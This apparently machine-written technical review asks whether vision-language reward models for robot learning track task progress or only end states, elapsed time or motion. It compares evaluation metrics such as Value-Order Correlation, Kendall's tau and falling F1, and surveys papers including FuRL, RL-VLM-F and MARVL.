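# Whether vision-language rewards track task progress or only end states

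## What the rewards are and how their quality is measured

A vision-language reward is a score for the behaviour of a robot or other agent, computed by a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input. The model compares images or video of the behaviour with a written task. Given a video of a robot arm and the words "put the block in the bowl", it might return 0.2 as the arm closes on the block and 1 once the block is in the bowl. Robotics researchers use these scores to train robots, pick good recordings from a large collection, and detect failures while a robot is working.

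Vision-language rewards are appealing because one model can serve many tasks. Engineers used to write a scoring rule by hand for each task, such as the distance from a block to a bowl plus a test for success, so the work grew with every new task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that try to replace that work. Many of these methods return a number that rises during a good run. Other quantities, such as elapsed time, rise too, so it takes some care to find out whether the number tracks task progress or one of them.

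The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, the situation changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. A whole run of situations and actions is a trajectory, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting for a little less:

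g = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The reward is the agent's only information about what its designers wanted, so the agent learns whatever behavior is rewarded, even if they didn't intend it.

### Three ways to get a score

Similarity rewards are the simplest kind. They rest on models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Its training pulled the embeddings of a picture and its matching caption together and pushed mismatched ones apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings directly as the reward:

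R(s) = (text · image(s)) / (‖text‖ ‖image(s)‖)

In this formula, "text" is the embedding of the task description and "image(s)" is the embedding of a picture of the current situation s. The reward approaches 1 as the two embeddings align. Using one-sentence prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", the researchers trained a simulated humanoid to do five of the eight tasks they tried. The successes included kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, doing the splits and standing with raised arms, all poses that a single picture can show. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) also used models from the CLIP family and aimed to reward the visual achievement of a goal. These early similarity rewards were therefore meant to recognise a finished scene. Using them to measure progress towards that scene is a further step, and the survey *Progress Reward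 Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the raw similarity score as closer to a semantic prior than to a calibrated measure of progress.

A prompted VLM is a general model that receives a question and may answer with a percentage, a yes or no, or a choice between two pictures. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) presents Generative Value Learning, which asks the model what percentage of the task is complete at each frame of a video. A more recent method, TOPReward, asks the model whether the trajectory completes the task and takes the log-probability of the answer "true" as the score. This question is about the end state, but the method uses the answer to score every moment before it. The model's confidence in "true" may grow in step with the work done, but nothing guarantees that it will.

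The third kind is a model that researchers have trained on robot video for this purpose. Robometer, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, starts from a VLM with 4 billion parameters and continues its training on more than a million recorded trajectories from 21 robot platforms. The model returns a progress score for each frame, a judgement of success, and, if it gets two videos, a preference between them. Its progress labels deserve attention. For an expert trajectory of T frames, which completes the task without detours, the label of frame t is

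pₜ = t / T

which is to say that the model learns progress from the clock. Hardly anybody has dense human labels for a million videos, and on a smooth successful run the clock is a fair stand-in. The Robometer team took several precautions against the obvious shortcut. It trained on comparisons with failed attempts, played stretches of successful video backwards with falling labels, and cut every video to the same number of frames so that length could not give the answer away. How far such precautions work is something only tests can settle.

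### What a score may follow

A reward score may track any of four things: the task state, the end state, elapsed time, or motion that resembles the task. The task state is which of the task's conditions hold at a given moment, and task progress puts that on a scale from 0 to 1. If the task is to put a block in a bowl, a score that tracks the task state rises when the block enters the bowl and drops if the block falls out, while a score that tracks the end state stays flat until the scene looks finished. A score that tracks motion rises as the arm reaches, closes its fingers, travels to the bowl and opens them, even if it never held the block. Liang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to wipe away a stain but sweeps a rag across the table and stops with the stain still there. A score that tracks motion, elapsed time or likeness to successful videos still rises in this case.

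This difference matters when training a robot. A score that only recognises the finished scene may always be correct, but an untrained policy rarely finishes a task, so nearly every attempt scores zero, whether the robot dropped the block or never moved. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives some indication of how much this matters. Its method gives each failed attempt partial credit according to how close its video embedding is to those of successful attempts from the same batch, without using text. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a policy's success rate rose from 48.9% to 99.2% after 200 training steps. Of the five weights tested for the partial credit, 0.8 did best, ahead of 1.0, and zero, which leaves only plain success and failure, did worst.

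A score can also peak in the right place and still be a poor guide. In MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must reach the top of a hill, Rocamonde and colleagues found that CLIP's similarity score peaked roughly at the summit, but its values along the slope were too badly shaped to train a policy. They then redrew the hill and car with realistic textures and filtered the embeddings using a second prompt that described the scene in its neutral state. With both changes, the curve resembled the slope of the hill and training succeeded.

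Rewarding the wrong behaviour is worse than giving no reward, because training reinforces that behaviour. If the score rewards motion that merely resembles the task, a robot can score as well with an empty gripper as with a full one, and with less effort. How much this matters depends on how the reward is used. Choosing the best of ten recorded attempts only requires ranking those ten correctly. A policy in training, however, searches over thousands of attempts for whatever raises the score, including behaviour that appears in no recording. Liang and colleagues argue that the more strongly a policy is optimized against a reward, the more accurate the reward needs to be.

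A reward model that misjudges progress can also distort evaluation, where the error is harder to notice. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing robots, uses a reward model to turn videos into progress curves and computes statistics from them, such as how far the robot got and how far, on average, it had slipped back from its best point so far. If the reward model's score rose with elapsed time regardless of what the robot did, every robot would appear to complete the task without ever slipping back.

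### A block, a bowl and three scorers

The task "put the block in the bowl" illustrates the differences. Progress is 1/3 when the robot holds the block, 2/3 when the block is at the bowl, and 1 when it lies in the bowl, with values in between while the arm is moving. A camera takes six frames of each run.

In the successful run, the arm works steadily and progress rises by a fifth per frame. In the near miss, the robot brings the block over quickly, sets it down beside the bowl and leaves it there. In the setback, the block gets into the bowl but sticks to the fingers as the arm withdraws, and the robot ends up holding it over the table.

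Three imaginary scorers rate these runs. The first outputs the true progress, so its column also serves as the ground truth. The second outputs full reward if it detects the end state and zero otherwise. The third, a clock control, does not use the images and outputs the fraction of the run that has elapsed.

| Run | Progress reader | End-state detector | Clock control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 |
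| Near miss | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 |
| Setback | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 |

To the clock, the near miss is a success. To the detector, it is the same as a robot that never moved.

Suppose a learner receives the score of each frame as its reward, without discounting. The clock gives every run a total of 3, so the learner has no reason to prefer one behaviour to another. If runs stop as soon as the task is done, the clock gives slower runs more reward. The perfect reader gives both the success and the near miss a total of 3, because the near miss reached 2/3 sooner and stayed there. An accurate score can therefore make a poor reward if it is simply summed over frames. The usual remedy is to reward the change in score from one frame to the next. These changes add up to the last score minus the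 first, so the perfect reader gives the three runs 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which is the desired order. The detector gives them 1, 0 and 0, and the clock gives each of them 1.

### Correlation with true progress

The most direct test compares the scores with the true progress of the same frames. Pearson's correlation does this for two series x and y:

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)² )

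The bars mark averages over the run. The result is 1 if one series is an increasing linear function of the other and −1 if it is a decreasing one.

On the successful run, the reader has a correlation of 1, the detector 0.65 and the clock 1. On the near miss the clock still has 0.83, since time and progress rise together for the first three frames and the later frames depart only mildly from that pattern. The clock's correlation drops sharply only on the setback, to about 0.31. The detector does better on that run, with 0.79, because its single 1 falls on the frame where progress peaks.

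This measure has two weaknesses besides the effort of labelling every frame. First, it ignores scale. A scorer whose output rose only from 0.90 to 0.95, in exact proportion to progress, would get a perfect 1, even though a rule that stopped the robot at a score of 0.9 would stop it at the start. Second, correlation is undefined when either series is constant. It can't be computed for the detector on the near miss, where every output is zero, or for any scorer on a run in which the arm never touches the block, because true progress is constant there. Such runs drop out of an average over correlations unless the evaluator adopts a convention for them, and they are among the runs where false credit would be easiest to see.

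### Monotonicity

Without labels for every frame, one can at least check that the score goes up during an expert trajectory. Monotonicity is the share of steps at which it does:

M = (number of steps with rₜ₊₁ > rₜ) / (T − 1)

The strict version, given in the supplement to *SRPO*, counts the steps at which the score rises. A looser version counts the steps at which the score does not fall. On the successful run, the detector's score rises at one step in five and never falls, so it gets 20% by the strict count and 100% by the loose one. A scorer that returned 0.5 at every step would also get 100% by the loose count.

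The strict count has the opposite fault of penalizing accurate scores, because real progress is uneven. A robot can wait, search, or line up a part for a long time and then finish a whole subgoal in a moment, so an accurate score for such a run will be flat for many steps. The clock gets 100% on every run under either count.

### Value-Order Correlation

Value-Order Correlation (VOC), which Ma and colleagues introduced along with their method, is the correlation between the frames' scores and their true time order. It needs no labels, only videos of people or robots doing the task well, so it is easy to run on hundreds of datasets. Two forms of the metric are in use under this name.

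The original is a rank correlation. It sorts the frames by their scores and compares the resulting order with the order in time:

VOC = rank-correlation( argsort(v₁, …, v_T), (1, …, T) )

If no two scores are equal, this is Spearman's correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to the ranks of the scores. The formula doesn't specify how to rank tied frames. The common convention is to give them their average rank. For the detector on the successful run, the five zeros then share rank 3 and the final 1 has rank 6, so the VOC is about 0.65. This is fairly high for a scorer that does not distinguish between the first five frames. If the software instead breaks ties by the frames' position in the video, both the detector and a constant score get a perfect 1.

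The other form of VOC correlates the raw scores with time, without ranking them first. Liang and colleagues use it for Robometer. The two forms differ when scores rise unevenly. For example, scores of 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1 get a rank-form VOC of 1 and a Pearson-form VOC of 0.96. The two forms agree for the detector's zeros and ones. *ReWiND* (2025), which introduces another trained reward model, reports both coefficients and notes that Spearman's captures monotonicity regardless of linearity. Readers have to check the formula as well as the name, since the supplement to *SRPO* names Spearman's coefficient but gives Pearson's formula on the raw values.

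VOC rewards tracking elapsed time rather than task progress, because Ma and colleagues define the value of frame t in an expert trajectory as t/T. A clock that reports only elapsed time therefore scores 1 on every video. An accurate scorer can score lower, even when the robot succeeds. For example, if the robot spends the first three frames looking for the block and then finishes quickly, true progress runs 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1. A scorer that reports this progress exactly gets a VOC of 0.94 in the rank form and 0.93 in the Pearson form. Liang and colleagues included the clock as a control in their own benchmark for this reason, and it scored higher on VOC than every real model. Ma and colleagues also note that VOC suits tasks whose frames have one natural order, which excludes wiping and stirring.

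### Separating successes from failures

Another family of measures looks at how attempts end. In the 2023 work of Rocamonde and colleagues this was already one of the main tests. They had people label situations as showing the goal or not, and checked whether the CLIP reward kept the two groups apart. The plainest version for whole attempts is the gap in final scores:

Δ = (mean final score of successes) − (mean final score of failures)

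The Robometer paper reports this figure, and so does *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026).

The clock cannot pass this test because it ends every run at 1, which makes its gap 0. If the failures are the near miss and the setback, the reader gives them 2/3 and 1/3, an average of 1/2, so its gap is 1/2. The detector gives both 0, so its gap is 1. By this measure the detector is twice as good as the reader, even though the reader's scores reflect the task state perfectly, because giving partial credit for partial work lowers a scorer's gap.

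A raw gap also means little without the spread around it. The standardised mean difference divides one by the other:

SMD = (μₛ − μ_f) / σ_pooled

σ_pooled = √( ((nₛ − 1)σₛ² + (n_f − 1)σ_f²) / (nₛ + n_f − 2) )

Here μ, σ and n are the mean, the standard deviation and the number of final scores, with s for successes and f for failures. The division strengthens the preference for all-or-nothing scores, since the failures' scores have no spread if a scorer gives them all the same low mark. The supplement to *SRPO* reports values between 159 and 181 on five real-robot tasks, with 700 successes and 300 failures each. If the final scores lie on the normalised scale from 0 to 1 that the supplement describes, the gap between the means can be at most 1, so the standard deviation of the failures' final scores can be hardly more than 0.01. The 300 failed attempts at each task would then have ended at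 very nearly the same score. They may all have failed to the same degree. Otherwise, values this large are what an end-state detector would produce, and they are poor evidence that the scores track degrees of progress.

Kendall's tau is better in this respect. It takes several attempts at the same task, ranks them by how complete they really were, and looks at every pair:

τₐ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (number of all pairs)

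Tied pairs count as neither correct nor incorrect but stay in the denominator. In the example, the true order is setback, near miss, success. The reader orders all three pairs correctly and scores 1. The detector gives the setback and the near miss the same reward, so it scores 2/3. The clock ties all three pairs and scores 0. Liang and colleagues compute this score for Robometer over failed, suboptimal and successful attempts. *ReWiND* uses two separate gaps for the same purpose, one between success and near-success and one between near-success and failure.

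Tau ignores every frame before the last. A scorer could output random values for the first five frames, score the sixth correctly, and still get a perfect tau. Tau also depends on how finely someone has graded the attempts. If all failures go into one class, the detector's tie between the near miss and the setback doesn't lower its tau.

### Detecting the steps where things get worse

The remaining measure checks, for each step between two frames, whether the score rises when the task state improves and falls when it gets worse. Direction is easier to label than an exact percentage, since people and models tend to be more reliable at comparing two things than at grading one. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* includes a benchmark of this type, RoboPulse++, made of intervals from robot runs, and Liang and colleagues adapt its method to one-second steps.

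Counting correct directions will not do, because falls are rare. In the videos of Liang and colleagues, 1,702 of the 17,381 steps at which the task state changed were falls, and a scorer that always answered "rising" would be right nine times out of ten. They therefore report the falling steps separately:

precision = correctly detected falls / all falls the scorer shows

recall = correctly detected falls / all falls that happened

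falling F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The clock never shows a fall, so its falling F1 is 0. On the setback run, the reader and the detector both score 1. The detector's score is luck, because it dropped from 1 to 0 as the block left the bowl only because the robot lost the last condition. If the robot had dropped the block halfway to the bowl, the detector would have shown no fall.

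Recall alone is easy to inflate. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning* hand-labels the windows in which a robot deviates from the task and reports the share of them in which the score drops by more than a set threshold from beginning to end. A model whose score fell steadily through every video could catch all of these deviations, because the measure does not penalize false alarms. Noisy scores also inflate recall, though less severely. If a score falls at random on a third of all steps, it will also fall on about a third of the real setbacks. Liang and colleagues address this by comparing a model's recall for a particular type of setback, such as a dropped object, with how often its score falls overall. No version of falling F1 accounts for the size of a drop, so a dip from 0.90 to 0.89 when the robot tips the whole bowl onto the floor still counts as a detection.

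### Which runs can tell the scorers apart

On the successful run, the progress reader and the clock produce the same six numbers, so no formula can distinguish them, and a thousand more runs of the same kind would not help. The success set in the *SRPO* supplement is close to this case. Its compilers hand-picked successful trajectories with approximately linear growth and left out any in which the robot dropped an object and had to fetch it again, so the clock would score very well on correlation and monotonicity on that set. Zhang and colleagues conclude more generally in their survey that benchmarks of successful, steadily advancing demonstrations cannot show whether a model distinguishes genuine progress from elapsed time.

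Distinguishing a reward that tracks task progress from one that simply rises with time requires runs in which progress stalls or reverses, as in a near miss, a long pause or a setback. Only the frames after progress and elapsed time diverge can show the difference. Distinguishing a progress reward from one that detects only task completion by their final scores requires failed runs that made partial progress. If the arm never reached the block in any of a test set's failed runs, both rewards end at 0 on all of them, and the completion detector appears to measure progress perfectly.

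## Image-text similarity along successful demonstrations

The easiest way to examine a similarity reward is to score every frame of a successful demonstration against the instruction and check whether the score rises over time. Several groups have done this since 2024, mostly in simulation. The scores were noisy enough that each group proposed a fix.

### From a frame to a score

The CLIP reward is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of a frame and its instruction. If s and g are the image and text embeddings scaled to length 1, the cosine is also a statement about distance:

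R = s · g = 1 − ½‖s − g‖²

The reward is highest when the image is most similar to the text. Any change that reduces this similarity lowers the reward, even one unrelated to the task, such as a change in lighting.

Rocamonde and colleagues reduce this problem with their second, neutral prompt ("a humanoid robot" as against "a humanoid robot kneeling"). Let b be the scaled embedding of that baseline. The line from b to g then stands for the change that the task should bring about. Any image embedding has a position c along this line, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal, and a remainder n at right angles to it. Written out in these terms, their regularised reward is

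R = 1 − ½[ (1 − c)²‖g − b‖² + (1 − α)²‖n‖² ]

The parameter α sets the strength of the regularisation. At 0 the formula gives the plain cosine, and at 1 it drops the remainder. Most values in between worked better than either extreme, perhaps because the line leaves out some relevant information. The regularised score still measures resemblance to the described scene, with less interference. Whether a half-finished task gets a c of about one half depends on where CLIP places images of half-finished tasks.

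Baumli and colleagues gave up the values in between. They listed the goals that an agent could reach in its environment and computed how well the current image matches the intended goal compared with all the others:

p = exp(s · g / τ) / Σ exp(s · g′ / τ)

The sum runs over every goal g′ on the list, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences count. At a temperature of 0.01, for example, a description whose cosine similarity is 0.03 higher than another's gets about 20 times the probability. If p exceeds a threshold, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends; otherwise it gets 0. This reward is designed to detect end states, and it worked as intended. Agents trained on it in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone also earned more of the true reward, which did not fall while the CLIP reward kept rising.

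In the phone tasks, the same researchers found that prompts of the form "Screenshot of [app] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [app]". They suspect this is because CLIP was trained on image captions, which makes a description of the successful state more useful than an action verb.

Captions usually say what a picture shows. Somebody might caption a photo "an open drawer", but hardly anybody writes "a drawer, 40% of the way out". CLIP's training did not require it to order unfinished states, for example by scoring a half-open drawer between a closed one and an open one. CLIP also scores one frame at a time, so a gripper on the handle of a half-open drawer gets the same score whether the robot is opening the drawer or pushing it shut. This does not necessarily prevent the score from tracking progress, because progress depends on the present state, and a single picture often shows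 how far a task has got.

### What a policy learns from the score

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang et al., 2024) compared the similarity score with the distance between the gripper and the goal during an expert run in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The instruction was "press a button from the top". The score partly tracked the gripper's approach, but it did not rise steadily as the distance shrank. The paper used CLIP's formula with embeddings from LIV, a model of the same type trained further on video, with the text matched to each video's last frame. Distance is an imperfect measure of progress, because the gripper can be just above the button without having pressed it.

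A second plot compared scores over 50 trajectories from an expert policy and a half-trained policy that never succeeded. The two sets of curves overlapped heavily. Some of the half-trained policy's frames scored at least as high as the frame in which the expert finished the task.

The researchers also trained policies on the score and traced where the gripper went. In window-close, it moved to the window and stopped near the handle without touching it. In door-open, it moved to where it would have been after opening the door and stayed there, again without touching the handle. The paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about whether these policies also received the ordinary reward for success. This makes no difference for door-open, because the arm never succeeded during training and so never earned that reward.

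The door-open result suggests that the score responded to part of the end state's appearance. In a picture of a successful attempt, the door is open and the arm is off to one side. The policy moved the arm to the side but did not open the door, which was the task. A good end-state detector would have given no credit for this. The arm is large, moves a lot and is easy to control, so the policy can easily change the picture by moving it. But the evidence is a single traced path, and the arm may have settled there for some unrelated reason. Fu and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would render the arm in that position with the door open and with it closed, then compare the scores.

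### Ranking later frames above earlier ones

FuRL, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, leaves the VLM as it is and trains two small networks on top of its image and text embeddings. The training uses a ranking loss. For a frame A that should score higher than a frame B, the loss is

ℓ(A, B) = max(0, r(B) − r(A) + δ)

where r is the similarity score and δ is a margin, set to 0.1. If A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.25, the loss is 0.05, and it reaches zero only when A leads by at least 0.1. The method applies this to two kinds of pairs. Frames from successful runs should outscore frames from failed runs, and within a successful run each frame should outscore the one ten steps earlier.

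All of this requires successful runs, which a policy stuck beside a closed door never produces. FuRL therefore adds a second agent, which learns only from the task's own reward and takes turns with the first at controlling the arm. Until the first success, the method ranks frames from failed runs by how close their embeddings are to a goal image's embedding. The table gives success rates after training, averaged over five random seeds.

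| Reward used in training | Door-open | Window-close | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 50% | 60% | 37% |
| Similarity only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Task reward and LIV similarity | 0% | 60% | 28% |
| Task reward and CLIP similarity | 60% | 60% | 38% |
| Task reward and LIV similarity, two agents taking turns | 80% | 80% | 54% |
| FuRL | 100% | 100% | 76% |

Similarity alone solved none of the ten tasks. Adding LIV's score to the task reward hurt performance on average, and adding CLIP's made almost no difference. The repair helped a good deal, but no method solved the two tasks with the clearest sequence of steps, inserting a peg and placing a puck, in which the robot must first grasp an object and then bring it somewhere.

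Part of the gain came from the ranking loss rather than the VLM's pretraining. A variant without the pretrained embeddings still beat the task reward alone, though it fell short of the full method. The instruction also helped, since replacing it with "None" usually made learning worse.

After the repair, the score on the button-press run was generally higher near the goal. This is weak evidence that the score tracks progress, because the loss had trained it to rise with time on successful runs. The scorer receives one frame at a time and no timestamp, but in an expert run the arm's position indicates the time almost as well. The comparison with failed runs discourages this shortcut, but only crudely. It requires every frame of a successful run to score higher than every frame of a failed one, so the first frame of a success, before any progress, should outscore the last frame of a run that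 nearly succeeded.

### Comparing two pictures instead of grading one

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, got a better curve by changing the question. Their method shows a prompted VLM (Gemini Pro for most tasks) two images from the robot's own attempts and asks it to describe both and discuss which comes closer to the goal. A second prompt turns the answer into a label: first image, second image or no difference. The method discards the pairs without a difference and trains a separate reward network on the rest. The network gives each image a number r, and training fits these numbers to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

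P(B better than A) = exp(r(B)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

Two images with equal numbers have even chances, and a lead of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73%.

For comparison, the researchers asked the same VLM to grade single images from 0 to 1 and trained a network of the same design on the grades. They then ran both networks along an expert trajectory in each of three Meta-World tasks and checked the outputs against measured progress. Progress was how far the drawer had come out in Open Drawer, how near the ball was to the goal in Soccer, and how near a cube was to a hole in Sweep Into. These measures are better than the gripper's position because they are based on the object the task is about.

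The network trained on comparisons followed measured progress more closely in all three tasks. On Open Drawer, the network trained on grades returned zero from beginning to end. Wang and colleagues think the VLM graded most training images 0, so the network could keep its error small by always predicting 0. The scores from CLIP and BLIP-2, a similar model, were noisy throughout.

A likely reason for the difference is that the grading prompt defines only the top of the scale, where 1 means the goal is achieved. It gives no standard for grading a drawer that is a third of the way out, so the VLM can reasonably give 0 to anything unfinished. The grades then show only whether the goal has been reached. When comparing two failed attempts, the VLM has to find a difference between them or decline to answer. This matters because nearly all of an untrained robot's attempts fail. The network also pools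 up to 20,000 comparisons per task, so scattered errors partly cancel out.

The method is less reliable when two images show similar progress. Wang and colleagues sorted the image pairs by their difference in true progress and checked the VLM's answers. The labels were right more often than wrong in every task, and accuracy generally improved as the difference grew, but errors and abstentions were common for nearly equal images. The learned reward curves show the same pattern, rising overall with many small dips, so a policy that takes a small step forward may receive a lower reward.

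On Sweep Into, the learned reward did not peak where progress was greatest. Yet the policy trained on it did better than one trained on comparisons from the simulator's own reward function, possibly because that function also rewards grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. How good a reward curve looks on one expert run is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a policy will learn from that reward.

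The researchers also simplified the problem by making the robot transparent in the Meta-World images, starting the gripper close to the object, and pointing the camera at the object. With the arm invisible, the score can't rise just because the arm is in the right place, which was the apparent failure in door-open. The experiment shows that comparisons can yield a usable measure of the object's state once that distraction is gone. On a real robot, the arm would have to be edited out of every frame.

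### The same curves in 2025 and 2026

Later work on the same simulated tasks also found this noise. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) scored an optimal door-opening run with LIV, and the curve again reflected progress only partly. Policies trained on the raw score failed, as did policies trained on comparisons derived from it. Like FuRL, their method, PrefVLM, trains small layers on top of a frozen model, but its labels are human judgements about which of two stretches of the robot's behaviour is better. These labels don't depend on the order of the frames as FuRL's do, because a person can rate a stretch as worse when the arm stops beside a closed door, however late in the run that happens.

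The adapted score, averaged over five expert trajectories each for Door Open and Drawer Close, ended higher and no longer dropped abruptly. PrefVLM matched a standard method while using 1,000 human labels instead of 2,000. The adaptation also needs a second training signal, in which the model predicts the robot's action from two successive frames. Without this signal, success rates rose and then declined. The human labels covered only the clumsy early policy, and the score generalised poorly to frames from the improved policy.

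Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, returned to the button-press task and plotted CLIP, LIV and FuRL scores along an expert run, with the simulator's own graded reward for reference. All three scores were volatile and often fell as the arm neared the button. The LIV and FuRL scores stayed below zero for the whole run, so even the finished scene's embedding pointed away from the instruction's. These results are less favourable to FuRL than those in its own paper, though each rests on a single trajectory. Negative values are compatible with FuRL's loss, which constrains only the order of scores, but the loss should have removed the drops near the goal.

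MARVL offers two explanations. The first is camera viewpoint: when the researchers embedded images of five tasks from three viewpoints, the embeddings grouped by viewpoint rather than by task. The second is that cosine similarity divides by the length of the embedding. Suppose an image embedding has a component of 3 along the text embedding's direction and 4 perpendicular to it. Its cosine similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. If the arm advances and the first component grows to 3.3, while some irrelevant change raises the second to 5, the similarity falls to 0.55, so the reward drops even though the image contains more of what the instruction describes.

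To repair the reward, Zhou and colleagues fine-tune CLIP on 500 images so that it separates the scene from the viewpoint. They also split each task into stages, each with its own text and target picture, and shrink every component of the image embedding that doesn't lie along the line from the stage's starting picture to its target. This last step resembles Rocamonde and colleagues' regularisation but uses pictures instead of the two prompts. If it removes 90% of the irrelevant component, the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in squared terms, improves a hundredfold. The proof that the reward then rises with progress assumes that, within a stage, the position along this line itself rises with progress on average. The proof therefore establishes how much noise the projection removes, but experiments have to test whether the reward tracks progress. On expert runs, the projected curve rose steadily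 where the raw one oscillated.

The stages matter for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues observe that a necessary intermediate state can look quite unlike the finished scene, so a single image of the final state often fails to characterise progress. Their method moves to the next stage when the current frame is similar enough to the stage's target. A person or a language model lists the steps in order in advance, so similarity only has to track progress from one step to the next. Removing either the stages or the projection slowed learning but did not reduce final success.

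### Videos that continue after the action

These curves provide limited evidence. FuRL's before-and-after comparison and MARVL's comparison of the three earlier scores each cover one run of one task. RL-VLM-F plots one run for each of three tasks, and PrefVLM averages five runs for each of two tasks. All of the tasks come from Meta-World. The curves come without a correlation with measured progress, so the reader has to judge the fit by eye. Most importantly, the plotted runs are all from experts, so the arm's position, the elapsed time and the task state advance together.

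*Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a few videos that continue after the instructed action is complete. The paper starts by criticising how LIV and similar models learn from videos of people at work. LIV matches the instruction to the last frame, and other models match it more strongly to later frames than to earlier ones. But a clip labelled "open cupboard" may continue after the cupboard is open, and the training then associates those words with whatever happens next.

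Their alternative, AcTOL, starts from CLIP and singles out no frame as the goal. Its main loss concerns differences in similarity. If frame j is closer in time to frame i than frame k is, then the scores should satisfy

|Sᵢ − Sⱼ| < |Sᵢ − Sₖ|

where S is the cosine between a frame and the instruction. Frames equally far from i in time should differ from it by about the same amount. A second loss keeps the embeddings of neighbouring frames close to a smooth path. The scores that satisfy the ordering condition best form a straight line in time, which is again the clock. The condition doesn't even determine the line's direction, since scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 have the same differences as 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The upward direction presumably comes from CLIP's original training, which already matched the words to pictures of the result.

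AcTOL's trained score nevertheless did more than track elapsed time. The researchers chose three clips that each show two consecutive actions, such as a person or robot doing something and then undoing it, and gave the model an instruction for one of the actions. The score rose during the matching action and fell during the other. In a clip with a cupboard, the scores of two earlier models, R3M and DecisionNCE, kept rising after the cupboard was open. In further clips with a single action, AcTOL's score rose slowly while the robot searched for the object and quickly once it made contact, much as real progress would.

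These clips separate the task state from elapsed time, which the expert runs could not do. However, there are few of them, and the researchers selected them. They also do not separate the object's state from the movement of the hand or arm, because a robot that undoes an action usually moves back the way it came. A clip in which the arm goes through the motions of opening a drawer while the drawer stays shut would separate the two.

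## Instructions paired with truncated, reversed and reordered behaviour

Editing a video of a success can turn it into an example of failure without new filming. A video of a character climbing down a ladder shows it climbing up when played backwards, and a video of a two-part task lacks the second part if it stops halfway. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) used such edits to test similarity rewards in three video games, then studied how errors in these rewards affect an agent in training. Their paper, *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, also circulated as *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*.

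In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game, the player collects keys and gets through a series of rooms. The researchers wrote 97 instructions for it, such as "climb down the middle ladder". The Minigrid task takes place in rooms drawn as simple shapes, where the agent has to touch at least three objects in a set order. Crafter is a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. Its agent forages, fends off monsters and, if it follows the instructions, works towards mining a diamond.

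Huang and colleagues tested two similarity rewards. Pixl2R embeds only the latest frame, while ELLM- embeds a stretch of the agent's run. For ELLM-, they used either CLIP with an added recurrent network, which processes the frames in order, or X-CLIP, a related model trained on videos with text. They fine-tuned the models on expert play, with 80,000 pairs each for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. X-CLIP did no better than CLIP overall. In Crafter, only 21% of the pairs it accepted were correct, compared with 98% for CLIP in the same role, so the researchers used CLIP for the remaining experiments. The results therefore provide little evidence about models trained on video from the start.

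### What the edited pairs scored

Each edit starts from a stretch of expert play paired with the sentence that describes it. The researchers reversed the order of the frames or negated the instruction ("do not climb down the ladder"). They also joined two pairs into one longer task, then swapped the halves of the video or the text, or cut one half off. As a control, they rephrased instructions without changing their meaning, which should leave the score high.

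Matched pairs scored high and unrelated pairs scored low, so the models had learned to connect behaviour with instructions. But edited pairs, most notably those with a negated instruction, also scored high in all three games, even though the fine-tuning had included similar pairs as examples to reject.

The most relevant of these edits for partial completion keeps the whole instruction and cuts the video after the first subtask. Negating the instruction is weaker evidence about progress, because language models are known to handle negation poorly and robots are seldom told not to do something. Cutting the instruction in half is also weaker evidence. It doesn't create a clear failure, since an agent that does two things has also done the first.

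Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores to two faults. The first, state entanglement, is that the score depends on shared words and objects, not on what the action changed. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share a verb and an object but lead to very different states. The second, composition insensitivity, is that the score barely depends on whether every part of the task is done, or in what order. For the task "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", a model may give a high reward once the agent has the tool. For "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance", it may reward doing the maintenance first, which could injure someone.

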